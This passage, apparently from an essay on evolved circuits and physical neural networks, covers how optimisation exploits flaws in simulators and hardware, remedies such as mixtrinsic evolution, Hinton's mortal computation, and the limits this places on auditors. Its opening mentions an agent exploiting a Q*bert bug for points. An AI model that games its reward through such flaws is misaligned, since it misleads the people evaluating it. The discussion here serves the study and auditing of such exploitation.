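This average does not penalise a design that works only when c equals c₀. Sticky actions would not remove the Q*bert bug that earned one player almost a million points, because the bug is in every copy of that version of the game. The random repeats might make the bug harder to trigger, but an agent that triggered it would still collect the points.

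Gordon and Bentley describe a similar problem with simulated circuits. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in SPICE, a standard simulator, but couldn't build them, partly because such simulators often allow extremely high currents. The circuits also evolved at a fixed temperature of 27 °C. Using 1,000 copies of the simulator, each with a different temperature and slightly different transistors, would have discouraged circuits that worked only at 27 °C, but a circuit that needed an impossible current would still have passed in every copy.

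Once someone notices the flaw, the simplest remedy is a restriction, such as a limit on the current. A team can also add a test platform with different flaws. Adrian Stoica and colleagues had the opposite problem to Koza's, because their circuits evolved on real hardware and sometimes failed in simulation. They began testing some candidates in each generation on hardware and the others in simulation, which they called "mixtrinsic" evolution. If each candidate is equally likely to get either test, a line of descent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding the hardware for ten generations, so a design that relies on an impossible current is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

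However, this also selects against useful physical effects that the simulator leaves out. Stoica and colleagues suggested that one could reverse the method to look for those effects, by rewarding circuits that behave differently on hardware than in simulation.

### Why an engineer might keep the dependence

Thompson and colleagues (1999) argue in *Explorations in design space* that conventional design explores only limited regions of the space of possible circuits. Thompson points out that to explore the rest on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions between every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the circuit. Dividing a circuit into separate parts avoids the need for these equations but leaves much of the hardware's behaviour unused. Whitley and colleagues consider it wasteful to design around manufacturing imperfections when evolution might be able to use them.

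Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his 32-cell tone circuit took up much less silicon than a human design would. He admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong, and he didn't build a conventional circuit on the same chip for comparison. The 32 cells also don't include any extra cells the circuit might need to work on every chip. If it does need more, part of the saving comes from having to work on only one chip.

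Garvie and colleagues' results suggest that engineers can keep some of the benefits of analogue hardware without making a circuit depend on one location. The controllers that worked in both halves still used analogue transistors freely, and only lacked the use of properties peculiar to one half. We don't know how much efficiency they lost, because the researchers don't compare their sizes with those of the controllers that worked in only one half.

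Sometimes a dependence on one device is deliberate. The components in an analogue chip rarely match their specification exactly, and Gordon and Bentley describe a project that used evolution to correct this in filters for mobile phones. Each chip's settings suited only that chip, but the manufacturer could use cheaper components and throw away fewer chips. The designers knew what the filter was supposed to do and which settings evolution could change, so a dependence on one device needn't make a circuit hard to analyse.

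Allowing the dependence may also lead to new kinds of sensor. If Layzell had switched the nearby PCs on and off during his trials, the evolved radio would probably never have appeared. That would have helped someone who wanted an oscillator, but someone looking for new sensors would have missed one.

An engineer might also require only the properties an auditor needs and leave the search otherwise free. The tone circuit in Thompson's experiment had a regular reset that made its long-term behaviour easier to predict. The experiment didn't require this reset, but a designer could. Evolution could still use unusual timing effects between resets.

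### When the learned function can't be copied

Physical neural networks are the most ambitious case for keeping the dependence. They use a physical process, such as currents in an analogue chip or light passing through a material, to do some of a neural network's calculations. An analogue chip might store each weight as an electrical conductance, so that the current through it gives the product of the weight and the input voltage. Manufacturing makes each conductance slightly wrong, and the chip actually calculates

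y = Σ wᵢ(1 + aᵢ)xᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight that the engineer sets, xᵢ is the input, and aᵢ is that component's error. Training on the chip can compensate without anyone measuring the errors. If the ideal weight is wᵢ*, training can settle on wᵢ = wᵢ*/(1 + aᵢ), which cancels the error exactly.

Now suppose someone copies these settings to a second chip with errors bᵢ. The effective weight becomes

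wᵢ*(1 + bᵢ)/(1 + aᵢ) ≈ wᵢ*(1 + bᵢ − aᵢ)

If the errors on the two chips are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5%, the standard deviation of the combined error on the second chip is about 7% (5% × √2). With the ideal weights, it would have been only 5%. Adapting to the first chip has therefore made the network a worse fit for other chips than if it had not adapted at all.

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" for computing in which the learned function is tied to one piece of hardware. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) says that software and hardware are no longer clearly separate in such a system, and that what the network has learned is lost when the hardware fails. By contrast, developers can load an ordinary neural network's saved weights onto another machine.

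Backpropagation is hard to use on such hardware because it requires an accurate mathematical description of the calculation, and the device has many unmeasured quirks. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm avoids this by adjusting the weights after running the network forwards twice, or three times in the predictive version, with no backward calculation. The 2023 paper calls the method "potentially promising" for analogue hardware, which is reasonable given how it works, but the claim doesn't rest on a demonstration on a physical device.

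An auditor of such a device can't run the same learned function on different hardware, so the most useful substitution test is unavailable. The auditor can still vary the temperature or supply voltage, but a test that damages the device may destroy the only copy. Exploitation is also harder to tell from drift. Even if the developers saved the settings from earlier in training, reloading them may not restore the earlier behaviour, because the device may have aged since.

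Testing one device gives less information about the others when each is trained separately. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure puts a limit only on that device's failure rate, so the same assurance for each of 1,000 devices takes 3 million trials. An auditor could instead give a shorter test to 60 devices chosen at random. If all 60 passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the devices would fail that test, but wouldn't know which ones.

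Engineers might avoid some of these problems by training an ordinary digital network to imitate the device. They could copy and examine that network freely, but it might reach the same answers by a different mechanism. It would also imitate the device only under the conditions they recorded, so examining it would not reveal a dependence on anything that stayed constant during the recording.
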